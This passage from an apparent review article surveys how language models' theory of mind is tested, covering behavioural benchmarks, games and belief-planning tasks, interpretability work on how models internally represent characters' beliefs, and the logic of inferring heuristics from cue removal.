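Suppose something the character likes is worth 10 points, something they dislike is worth 0, and the walk or the wait subtracts 4. The box is worth 0 and the basket 10 − 4 = 6, so the character crosses the room. By the same calculation, the filmgoer chooses the later screening. A character who liked both fruits would get 10 points from the box and stay there. The actual contents don't affect the choice, because the character acts on beliefs.

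### How well GPT-4o's answers carried over

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based model of human reasoning, and with simplified versions of that model that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full model best in both worlds, but the match was weaker in MovieWorld, where the next best match was a version that ignored beliefs.

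They then checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. They also reversed the problem, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what the character must believe, want, or both.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Situations per world | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 243 | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Beliefs | 54 | .78 | .68 to .85 |
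| Desires | 162 | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Muchovej and colleagues argue that a single abstract model of minds would produce correlations close to 1 between answers in the two worlds. Only the inferences about beliefs came near that. For desires, GPT-4o's answers in one world barely predicted its answers in the other.

The test has a weakness that the researchers partly acknowledge. The expected answer is "box" in 85 per cent of the 243 situations and "basket" in the other 36, because the walk is worthwhile only if the character expects nothing but disliked fruit in the box and something better in the basket. GPT-4o's answers matched the full model better than they matched a rule of always choosing the box, so GPT-4o was doing more than following that rule. But the correlation for actions depends heavily on a small number of situations.

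The two worlds also may not be equivalent in those situations. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. That person could sensibly wait 85 minutes for a pure action film, whereas the matching character in ContainerWorld should just open the box. A reader who made only this exception to the rules would change 18 answers, and the correlation between the worlds would fall to .78. If the reader also thought an action-romance was not worth the wait when the early film was a romance, the correlation would be .41, lower than GPT-4o's, even though 85 per cent of the answers would still match between the two worlds.

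Human answers would show how much this matters, but Muchovej and colleagues report none for either world. They use their rule-based model as the human standard, and it gives matching answers in both worlds by design. People might also make different assumptions in the two worlds when they infer desires. When a character opens a box of apples, a reader learns little about whether the character likes oranges and has to rely on what people usually like. Someone who likes apples may be more likely to like oranges than an action fan is to like romance.

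It would also be useful to correlate GPT-4o's responses to two wordings of the same situation in ContainerWorld. Ullman found that a stray space could reverse GPT-3.5's answer, so rewording alone might lower GPT-4o's correlations. If it lowered them to about .5, the change of setting would have had little further effect.

### From actions back to beliefs and desires

GPT-4o might have had a separate, workable model of behaviour for each world, so Muchovej and colleagues checked whether its predictions were consistent with its inferences within a single world.

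Suppose a character believes a box holds oranges and a basket holds apples, and walks to the basket. Suppose also that GPT-4o predicts this walk with a probability of .90 if the character likes only apples, .10 if they like both fruits and .05 if they like only oranges. These probabilities sum to 1.05. If the three desires were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of .90/1.05, or about 86 per cent, that the character likes only apples. A consistent model should give roughly that answer when asked directly what the character likes.

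This assumes that the model weighs probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers therefore added a more lenient check. They fed GPT-4o's inferred belief or desire back into the prediction task and tested whether it led to the action GPT-4o had been asked to explain. Many different beliefs and desires can pass this check.

GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores that Muchovej and colleagues expected on both measures in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", but falling short of near-perfect scores doesn't establish that. The finding still counts against the idea that GPT-4o uses one consistent model for each world. The mismatch between fruit and films can't explain the finding, because each comparison is made within one world.

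Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their conference abstract, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, limits its conclusion to that model. In the full paper, they define theory of mind as a causal theory of behaviour and doubt that language models in general have one. They argue that other language models also have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns.

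### Stories generated from an event plan

StorySim, a story generator made by Getachew and Saparov, lets a researcher fix a few key events and fills in the rest at random. For example, Bob and Alice may meet in one room at step 10. At step 11 Alice goes to a second room while Bob watches, and later she moves to a third room when Bob can't see her. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the correct answer is the second room. Dozens of irrelevant movements by other characters surround these events.

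GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100 per cent on a five-event copy of the Sally–Anne story. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent and R1 scored 87 per cent. Twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96 per cent on 50 StorySim stories each. The models' lower scores on random stories suggest that their perfect scores depended partly on the familiar plot.

Getachew and Saparov also moved the same event plans to other settings, where characters jumped into holes in a field or joined phone calls instead of entering rooms. GPT-4's accuracy was similar in all three settings in most conditions. This looks like better transfer than GPT-4o showed between fruit and films, but the new settings changed less, since every story still consisted of people joining and leaving groups. Average accuracy is also a looser measure than the correlation Muchovej and colleagues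 used, because a model can score 75 per cent in two settings and make its mistakes on different problems.

StorySim can also separate tracking minds from tracking the world. In stories of 100 events, Getachew and Saparov asked three versions of a question:

- *Minds.* Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- *People in the world.* When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?
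- *Objects in the world.* The same question about three objects that somebody moves from room to room.

All three have the same answer. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models were all less accurate on the first question than on the second. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 9 points on the first question, despite being two years apart.

Part of the gap may come from something other than reasoning about minds. The second question tells the model which event to look for, whereas the first requires it to work out that the relevant event is the last time all three were together. A model could therefore lose points by failing to identify that event. The question about the world also wasn't always easier. GPT-5.4 got 19 of the 100 world questions wrong, but answered the matching question about minds correctly in ten of those cases.

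Replacing people with objects made almost no difference to the accuracy of the GPT and Qwen models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more accurate about objects. That was the only clear difference in this comparison, although the paper's abstract mentions models that did better with people.

The errors give some idea of what the models did instead of tracking beliefs. Getachew and Saparov expected them to name the character's latest location but found no significant sign of this. The most common wrong location was the place where the two characters first met. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of six models at first-order questions and the worst at second-order ones, where it made this mistake far more often than GPT-4 or R1. Many other failures did not involve a wrong location. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked the information, and R1 sometimes ran out of space while retelling the story.

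### Logic puzzles in old and new settings

Epistemic-logic puzzles reduce the problem further, to who can see what and who has said what. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generated such problems and put them into English. Making models larger, up to 174 billion parameters, did not reliably raise their accuracy above chance. GPT-4 did better but still made mistakes.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared familiar and new settings directly. In the classic Muddy Children puzzle, each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if their own is. In one new version, ten gymnasts each have a list showing which of the others reached the final, and the coach announces that at least one gymnast reached it.

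Suppose you are a gymnast and see one finalist on your list. In the first round, that finalist says she knows her own result. She can know it only if she sees no other finalists, so you did not reach the final. You work this out by reasoning about what she can see, and the sport is irrelevant.

Gabay and colleagues used three classic settings and wrote four new ones. They also made a harder version in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. In the standard version, a formula gives the round in which each person learns the answer. The harder version has no such formula, so the solver has to list every possible arrangement and cross off those that conflict with each round of replies. With ten people, at least eight of whom have the hidden property, the solver starts with 56 arrangements.

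Each score below is the average of a model's performance on puzzles whose answer is "yes" and its performance on puzzles whose answer is "no". A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about .5.

| Model | Standard, classic setting | Standard, new setting | Random views, classic setting | Random views, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | .58 | .61 |
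| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 | .60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .34 | .56 |
| GPT-5-nano | .99 | .94 | .28 | .08 |

These models had almost no trouble with the standard puzzles in the new settings, so they did not depend on the familiar story about muddy foreheads. But all four did badly when the people in the puzzle had different views. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the type of puzzle and apply its known solution, but have limited ability to work out from scratch what others know.

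GPT-5 did better on the random-view puzzles in new settings than in classic ones, which gives some support to the first half of that explanation. A familiar setting may have prompted a solution that no longer applied, much as Claude called the flower story a classic false-belief task and gave the usual answer. The second half is less certain, because the random-view puzzles also require keeping track of far more information. People would probably struggle with them too, but the study has no human data. GPT-5-nano's score of .08 is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it often answered "I don't know", an answer that was never correct in these puzzles, perhaps because it did not complete a long calculation.

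Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the standard Muddy Children puzzle, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The format probably contributed to the low scores, because models had to put their answer on the first line and explain it afterwards. Only models that reason before responding, which include all four in the table, had a chance to work out the answer first.

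These puzzles keep ordinary words and meaningful settings. A more direct test of bare content would be to tell the same false-belief story twice, once normally and once with invented words for the people, places and objects. Babarczy and colleagues came close to this by using invented animals, but their stories don't require reasoning about beliefs.

### A game played with letters

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had both people and models play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. For the models, the researchers replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models have habits in the ordinary game. The opponents had three levels of sophistication, each reasoning one step further about the other player than the one below. To win, a player had to reason one step further than the opponent.

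Against every opponent, GPT-5 scored higher than the 172 people in the comparison. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. DeepSeek's chat model scored below people overall and did much worse against the more sophisticated opponents.

The models did not play the version with ordinary moves, so the experiment doesn't measure how the letters affected their performance. The comparison with people is also inexact, because people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, whereas the models were given the full history.

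In a second game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. GPT-5's performance did not differ significantly from that of 67 people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 did much worse. All three improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, but only GPT-4.1 then did as well as people.

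Some of the improvement with that instruction may have come from the models becoming less predictable, which doesn't require an accurate idea of what the employer expects. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were right less often than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, a pattern that an employer that adapts can easily exploit. Across all the groups, those that changed their choice more often earned more.

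### Planning what somebody will believe

In a false-belief story, the events have already happened and the model reports how they affect a character's beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed this by giving models a belief to produce in someone. The models could direct people between rooms and move or change objects, but they couldn't persuade anyone by talking.

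One goal is that Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really in the reception and she is in the cafeteria. A solution takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception.

If the player swaps the last two steps, Olivia sees the laptop being taken away and the plan fails. Harder goals combine up to three such beliefs or concern what one person believes about another's belief. The researchers set 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. They also turned each goal into a story with questions, and counted a model as successful only if it answered every question correctly.

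| Test-taker | True-belief goals achieved | False-belief goals achieved | All questions right on false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% | 10% |

GPT-5 clearly outscored people on false-belief goals and about matched them on true-belief goals. Claude 3 Haiku's results show why both kinds of goal are necessary. It did about as well as people when nothing had to be hidden, so it could evidently operate the environment, but it achieved only one of the 440 false-belief goals.

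The last two columns show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at answering questions about false beliefs but could seldom create them. A test made only of questions, such as a vignette, would have ranked it above GPT-5. GPT-5 did about equally well at both tasks. It achieved 74 of the 102 goals whose questions it had failed, so its success at planning did not depend on being able to answer questions about the finished story. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems presented as actions.

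The task is easier than it may seem because each goal states the belief in words and the other characters go wherever the player sends them. The simplest goals can also be met with the same three steps: the player shows the character the object in the desired place, sends the character away, and then moves the object. The researchers accept that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts.

The human score is a rough benchmark as well. The 40 participants came from an online platform and had passed two practice tasks. They used a visual drag-and-drop version of the tasks because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with text. Each of the 600 tasks was attempted by one participant.

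Slater and colleagues also report that the models' success varied more across settings than people's did, which they take as a hint that the models rely more on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak on false-belief goals. The variance of GPT-5's success rate over the five settings was .0017, compared with .0005 for people. With 88 false-belief goals in each setting, chance alone could produce a variance of about .0019 at GPT-5's success rate. GPT-5 seems to have handled these goals about as well in the wedding setting as in the hospital setting. Its results varied more on true-belief goals, where the variance was .0098.

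### Noticing one's own ignorance

Vignettes also let the reader see everything that happens from outside the story. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Christopher Ackerman made the model a player in the story who may have missed something. The player and a teammate compete against two opponents in a room with containers, where objects move and people come and go. At the end, one person must name what a container holds, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the player can ask someone what a container holds or tell someone, with a penalty of half a point for either, or can pass without a penalty.

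The player should tell the teammate about a change that the player saw and the teammate missed, and should pass if the teammate is up to date. In the self-knowledge version, the player has to give the answer. If the player has left the room and others have stayed behind, the player should ask the teammate, because the contents may have changed.

The setting was probably new to the models. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Six of the phrases did not occur.

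The scores below are averages for the more capable of the 28 models, responding without writing out any reasoning. In the middle column, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. In the last column, the model answered a direct question about the story instead of choosing a move.

| Whose knowledge | Choosing a move from the story | Choosing a move from a list of who knows what | Answering a direct question |
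|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate's | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| The model's own | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on the self-knowledge task, the same score a player would get by always passing. Ten human players did about equally well on every version of the game, but Ackerman recruited them through online groups for people interested in AI alignment and doesn't treat them as typical.

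Passing can be a reasonable choice. A player who asks gets half a point if the teammate is honest, while a player who passes gets a full point if the contents haven't changed. So a player who thinks the apple is probably still in the box should pass, even knowing that it might be gone. But this can't explain all of the failures. The models also did poorly when asked whether they knew for certain what the container held. And they nearly always chose to ask when the list reminded them that things can happen while they are out of the room, even though the reminder didn't change the payoffs.

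Written reasoning helped a lot. In one scenario, somebody put an apple in the box and the player then left. GPT-5 chose to pass when it didn't reason first, but when it did, it noted that the others were still in the room and could have moved things, and it asked its teammate. Several recent models reached the human level on self-knowledge with reasoning. They succeeded more often when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" than as "you", but this is only a correlation, and some models that often wrote "I" kept insisting that they knew.

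The game also exposed a weakness in how models use what they know about others. Six capable models, answering without written reasoning, correctly named the object in a teammate's false belief 99.7 per cent of the time. A largely overlapping group averaged only 64.3 per cent accuracy when deciding whether the teammate needed to be told. Most errors came from telling teammates things they already knew. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave up half a point to tell its teammate about an orange that the teammate had watched someone put in the bag. A question about a false belief can't detect this error, because the teammate in such a story always needs to be told.

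## What models compute internally when they track beliefs

All the tests so far judge models by their answers. Harder tests rule out more shortcuts, but they can't rule out all of them. In the mirror test, for example, a child or animal passes if it sees its reflection and reaches for a dot on its own forehead. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that would pass without recognising itself, because it is built to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

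When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also search inside it for a representation of what a character believes, separate from what is true in the story, and check whether the model's answer depends on it. They have found such representations in several open-weight models, and changing them changes the answers. But the stories in these experiments usually state who saw or believed what, so the results provide little evidence about what happens inside models when stories leave this out.

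### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token at each layer. A probe might be trained to predict whether a character believes that a pitcher contains oat milk. If it predicts this correctly for new stories, the activations contain that information.

The model may not use this information, because activations also hold a great deal that doesn't affect the answer. To find out, researchers change an activation and observe the answer, which is called a causal intervention. They often copy the activation from a second story that differs in one respect. If the answer changes as it would if the first story had that difference, the model uses the copied information. Adding and subtracting the think vector was also a causal intervention.

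*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that model interacting agents. Probes could read each agent's beliefs from the activations, but the researchers treated this as only correlational evidence. They then replaced those beliefs with beliefs from another sequence and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Blending the two sets of beliefs produced intermediate predictions.

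### What Noor believes about the milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B. They took stories from BigToM, a set built from a common template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers added a statement about the milk to each version.

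| Ending | Statement: the pitcher contains | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | no | yes |

A probe that detected only the words "does not see", or only the kind of milk, would classify Noor's belief correctly half the time. A more accurate probe would need activations that combine both pieces of information.

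Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on each attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another. In Mistral, the best head gave 97.8 per cent accuracy on whether the statement was true and 78.3 per cent on whether the character believed it. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true, but on most heads they did no better than chance on the character's belief. The heads that did better on belief were mainly in the middle layers.

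The researchers then shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right.

| Model | Direction of the shift | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
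| Mistral | the character believes it | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral | the character believes it, but it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | the character believes it, but it is false | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The third row shows that a probe can read the character's belief even when moving the activations along the probe's direction changes almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger representation of the facts may have outweighed the change. Only the direction that contrasted the character's belief with the facts had a large effect.

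The two models also improved in different ways. A model that gives the same answer whether or not the character saw the change gets exactly one of the two versions right. By the figures in the table, the shift reduced the share of scenarios with this result from 66 to 35 per cent in Mistral but increased it from 46 to 61 per cent in DeepSeek. Mistral became better at telling the two situations apart, while DeepSeek mostly became more inclined to give the false-belief answer, much as models do when a sentence contains "thinks".

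The direction carried over to other questions and stories, though with smaller effects. When Mistral had to predict what a character would do, the shift derived from belief questions raised its accuracy on false belief from 30 to 40 per cent. On ToMi, whose stories consist of short statements such as "Evelyn exited the cellar" and "Owen moved the belt to the envelope", accuracy on false belief rose from 63.8 to 71 per cent, although overall accuracy rose by less than 2 points. No sentence in the printed ToMi example states that Evelyn did not see the move, so the direction probably detects more than the words "does not see".

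### Following a story through a 70-billion-parameter model

These experiments don't show how a model gets from the events of a story to a character's belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. A container's contents take the place of the object's location in the Sally–Anne test.

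The researchers found a process they call a lookback. The model stores a piece of information at the word where it occurred and labels it. When a question requires that information, the model uses a matching label to retrieve it.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model reaches "coffee" as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, it labels Bob and the bottle as the first character and first object, and Carla and the cup as the second of each.
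2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at the word "coffee" holds copies of Carla's and the cup's labels, along with coffee's own label as the second drink. This binds the character, the object and its contents together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels travel to the last token of the prompt, arriving by layer 34. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink".
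4. In layers 34 to 52, the last token holds this label but not yet the word itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the label to find "coffee" and fetches the word.

The best evidence for this account comes from copying activations between two stories. In the second story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activation of the last token from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 of their test cases, because the activation held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. There the activation held the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. An association between Carla and a particular drink could not have produced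 this answer.

A further step handles who saw what. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", because nothing indicates that Bob saw Carla fill it. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the right answer to "coffee". The model gives this sentence its own label, which the researchers call a visibility ID, and later uses a copy of that label to look back at the sentence.

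To test this, they took activations from a story in which Bob can observe the other character and copied them into one in which he cannot. Copying them at the visibility sentence made the model answer as if Bob had watched, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying them at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the model's answer changed only when they copied both sets together. A lookback would predict this, because it retrieves information by matching a marker at the question and answer to one at the visibility sentence, and changing only one breaks the match. The lookback probably retrieves the label of the person Bob can see, which the model would then use to find her drink, but stories with only two characters could not confirm this.

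Prakash and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They repeated some of the experiments on BigToM to see whether the process depended on their own stories. The label for the answer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, and they also found signs of the visibility lookback. Changing one element of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent, so they could not repeat every test and call this evidence preliminary.

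A more basic limitation is that the CausalToM stories contain no false beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what it holds or has no belief about it. The main experiments therefore show how the model separates knowledge from ignorance, and only the additional tests on BigToM include characters whose beliefs are false. Much of the process would also be the same if the question were simply what Carla put in the cup, since only the visibility step concerns what somebody knows.

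### A blue belief and a red cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, later tested models on texts in which a character's belief contradicts reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. The models had to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the real cup. The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

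Steele and colleagues swapped small parts of the activations between texts to find which parts controlled the answer. One part, at the token that names the colour, encoded the colour. Replacing it changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief, so this part did not determine whether the colour was the real one or the one someone believed.

Another part, which the researchers call a router, came at the end of the question and selected between belief and reality. Without intervention, the models usually completed "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers then inserted the router from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour. Every time, the answer switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour in the other text. The inserted router had therefore changed which view of the cup the model reported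 without supplying the answer.

A search like this can find something that can be used to steer a model but plays no part in its normal operation. To rule this out, the researchers removed the router while the model was running normally. OLMo 2's accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 95.6 per cent to zero. Removing the matching router for reality reduced accuracy on the real colour from 100 to 2.2 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

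The study also found that, in one version of Qwen, a probe on the colour token identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but an intervention showed that the part of the token's activation that controlled the answer did not encode this distinction. Someone who had used only the probe might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that token.

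These texts state the belief outright, so the models didn't have to infer it. In another set, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna, so she should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer accordingly in 99 per cent of cases. The inferred colour was also stored largely in the same part of the activation as a stated colour. But the researchers tested the router only on stated beliefs, so they did not show that it selects inferred beliefs the same way.

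The router that worked for "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", again in one version of Qwen. All the experiments used a small number of sentence templates, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

The same kind of router also works where no mind is involved. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used texts in which a thing has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. The part of the activation that controlled one of these contexts also controlled the others, including belief, with 71 to 89 per cent of the full effect. These models seem to separate Anna's belief from the facts in much the same way as they separate a painting from the thing it shows.

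Keeping a belief separate is also easier than working out what it should be. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in the companion paper, was partly relying on the order of events in the stories about Carol, since its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter she saw acted first or last. Whether such a general mechanism counts as theory of mind is disputed.

*Mechanist* (2026), named after an AI system for running interpretability research, reports attention heads in Pythia and OLMo models that help to separate facts about the world from a speaker's own beliefs and from beliefs attributed to someone else. Disabling these heads affected the corresponding abilities. In Pythia-1B, the heads became influential at about the same point in pre-training as the abilities appeared.

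### Damage to a few parameters

Interventions can also target a model's parameters, which stay the same from one story to the next. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small change to each parameter would affect answers to false-belief stories and their controls. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded any that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and set the remaining ones to an average value. Changing roughly 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters this way noticeably lowered its scores, while random changes did not.

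The researchers used Kosinski's stories for the test. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for four of the 15 models. The last column gives the average over all eight versions of the stories.

| Model | False belief, contents | Character looks inside | False belief, transfer | Character learns of the move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 32 | 42 → 50 | 48 → 20 | 73 → 50.5 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
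| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 41 → 17 | 68 → 64 | 47 → 23 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 25 | 80 → 52.5 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 70 → 55 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74 → 73 | 50.5 → 41 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 77.5 → 78.5 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

The losses were not specific to false belief. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, accuracy rose to 96 per cent on false beliefs about contents but fell to 17 per cent when the character had looked inside. The damaged model evidently repeated the label more often, regardless of what the character had seen. The averages somewhat exaggerate the typical effect, because Wu and colleagues tried a range of selections for each model and reported the most harmful.

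The damaged models were also worse at copying a passage of text, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues traced these problems to rotary position embedding, which most of the models use to represent each token's position in a text. Jamba does not use this method, and the researchers found no set of parameters that significantly lowered its scores when altered.

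A model that has trouble locating earlier words will have trouble with any story that depends on who put what where. The sensitive parameters are therefore better described as helping the model find things in a text than as storing theory of mind. This would fit the lookback account, which depends on finding the right earlier word, but nobody has tested whether damaging these parameters disrupts lookbacks. Zhu and colleagues' intervention was more selective, since shifting Mistral's activations left its MMLU score almost unchanged.

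### Stories that state who saw what

None of these studies removed cues from a story and compared the model's activations before and after. Their stories mostly supply the information that a reader of a reduced story would have to infer. The BigToM stories state whether the character noticed the change. Prakash and colleagues added sentences about who could observe whom, and their prompt explained that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. The easy task had a practical use, because they could trace a successful process only in a model that reliably gave the right answer.

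ToMi comes closest to a test with fewer cues, since the reader must infer from Evelyn's departure that she missed the move. The gain on ToMi was modest. Steele and colleagues note that Matteo Bortoletto and others found belief representations to be brittle when the prompt changed, although editing the activations could correct the resulting errors. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such representations become more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models, which might help explain why the small models in Babarczy and colleagues' experiment lost so much accuracy.

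Researchers could test this directly, because those small models are open-weight. False-belief stories would work better than the Strange Stories, since the answer is a single word. Researchers could locate the visibility label in a story that states that Sean did not see the book being moved, then delete that statement and leave only the fact that he was in the kitchen. If the label still formed but the model answered wrongly, the model would be failing to use what it had inferred, as Gu and colleagues concluded from SimpleToM. If the label no longer formed, and copying it in from the full story restored the right answer, the model would have been relying on the deleted statement for an inference it could not make itself.

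## What success or failure without cues implies about mental-state reasoning

Researchers often conclude that a model was relying on heuristics if its accuracy falls after they remove cues, and they are more willing to credit it with reasoning about minds if its accuracy holds up. Babarczy and colleagues cautiously drew both conclusions from one experiment on the Strange Stories. The scores alone don't establish either conclusion, because each also depends on how likely the same scores would be if the other explanation were true. Researchers who agree on that likelihood can still disagree about what a theory of mind is.

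### From lower accuracy to heuristics

The argument from cue dependence has three premises:

1. The reduced story still supports the original answer.
2. The model lost accuracy because the cues were gone, and not because the text had become odd or unclear.
3. A model that worked out what the characters believed or wanted would have kept its accuracy.

In Babarczy and colleagues' experiment, the students' small loss supports the first two premises, at least on average. The third is weaker, because deleting cues can remove the evidence an inference needs. For example, nobody can work out what Sean believes about the book if the story no longer mentions that he was in the kitchen. Even when enough evidence remains, the reader may need more steps to reach the answer and could make a mistake at any of them.

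Suppose the full story leaves the reader one step to work out and the reduced story leaves three. A reader who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will fall from 90 per cent accuracy on the full story to 73 per cent (0.9 cubed) on the reduced one. A reader who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will fall only from 98 to 94 per cent. Neither reader uses a heuristic, but the weaker one looks far more dependent on cues. The small models and GPT-4o differed in much the same way.

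How strongly a drop in performance favours heuristics depends on how much more likely the drop is if the model uses a heuristic than if it makes real but error-prone inferences. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the drop is 90 per cent with a heuristic and 60 per cent with error-prone inference. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should end up only 60 per cent confident in the heuristic. If the chance with error-prone inference were only 15 per cent, the ratio would be 6 and the confidence would rise to 86 per cent.

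Human controls help to estimate how likely a reader who infers mental states is to succeed without the cues. If people's accuracy drops little when they read the same reduced text, mental states can still be inferred from what remains. But this holds only for readers about as reliable as people, and a model with 8 billion parameters might infer mental states less reliably than a university student does.

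The direction of a model's errors is often more informative than their number. Occasional slips should pull its score towards chance, whereas following a rule makes it consistently wrong wherever the rule gives a different answer from the character's belief. GPT-4's scores of zero when the containers were transparent, or when the object sat on top of them, look more like the result of a rule. They aren't conclusive, though, because a model that doesn't infer that people notice what is in front of them would make the same mistake in every story, however well it reasoned afterwards.

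People also respond to cues. The word "thinks" pushed Trott and colleagues' participants towards the starting location about as strongly as it pushed the median model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that adults, like the larger models, seem to find the true-belief passages somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, while young children show the reverse. Few people would conclude from this that adults lack a theory of mind. A reader can be influenced by a cue and still keep track of what the character saw, so a test has to measure both the cue's influence and the tracking.

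### Help that lowers the load and help that gives away the answer

Developmental psychologists often reason the opposite way, and treat success on the easier version of a task as evidence of ability. Hu and colleagues describe a long debate about when theory of mind appears in children, in which simpler tasks revealed some ability in children who would fail similar tests. The harder versions had auxiliary demands, which are demands on other abilities, such as memory or vocabulary. By the same reasoning, a language model's score on the full stories would better measure its ability, and its failure on the reduced ones would reflect the extra demands.

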